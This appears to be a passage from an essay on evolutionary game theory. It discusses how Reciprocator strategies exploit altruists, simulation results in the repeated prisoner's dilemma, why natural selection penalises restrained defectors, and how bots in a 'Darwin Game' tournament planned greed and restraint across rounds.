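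The altruist is safe for a while because it is hard to tell from another Reciprocator. Both help at first, so the Reciprocator learns to distinguish them only slowly over 20 private interactions, whereas it can often identify a selfish player after a few. An altruist reveals itself by helping a player who has just refused to help it. In a group of four Reciprocators, three altruists and three selfish players who can all watch one another, the Reciprocators identify the altruists much faster because they see them helping players known to be selfish.

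In simulated evolution with ten players, the average benefit was five times the average cost and 2.5% of actions were errors. Selfish players were the most common type if each pair met fewer than three times, and Reciprocators were the most common if pairs met more often than that or exactly three times. The population's average payoff was also highest where Reciprocators were most abundant, so their success came largely from cooperating with one another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat, extortion strategies and several others. Reciprocators were the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested.

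Exploiting altruists may have had a further benefit in these simulations. If Reciprocators always treated altruists as well as they treat each other, altruists could become common by chance in a small population, even without an advantage, and selfish players could then invade by exploiting them. By exploiting altruists itself, a Reciprocator helps to keep their numbers down, which is the opposite of farming them. But it chooses the action with the highest utility in the current game, without considering later populations.

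### Selection and planning

Natural selection responds even less to future payoffs, and it works against defectors that spare cooperators. Suppose that some defectors in the original two-player population spare a fraction h of the cooperators they meet. On average, they earn h fewer points per meeting with a cooperator than other defectors, and the same from everyone else. The ratio of restrained to unrestrained defectors therefore falls at the proportional rate hx, where x is the cooperators' share of the population. If cooperators are 60% of the population and the restrained defectors spare half of them, the ratio falls at a rate of 30% per unit of time.

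Exploiters who show restraint meet the same cooperators as those who don't, so any later benefit goes to both equally. Selection can favour restraint only if those who practise it, or their descendants, get more than their share of the benefit. That might happen if they lived apart from other exploiters, but it can't if everyone meets at random.

The entrants in the Darwin Game were not limited in this way. An entrant decides how every copy of their program will behave in every round, so the choice resembles a UDT agent's choice of policy. Several entrants used this to plan for changes in the pool. Against a program that always chose 3, MeasureBot gave way during the first ten rounds, alternated between 2 and 3 in the middle of the game, and did not let itself be outscored from round 100. The clones gradually became greedier towards outsiders between rounds 10 and 60. Mowshowitz gave up some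 points to leave attackers with fewer copies later.

These plans were meant to survive rivals or starve them. The clones and MeasureBot exploited the weakest players immediately. Under the rules of that game they were right to, because a program that always chose 0 could not have left descendants even if they had spared it.
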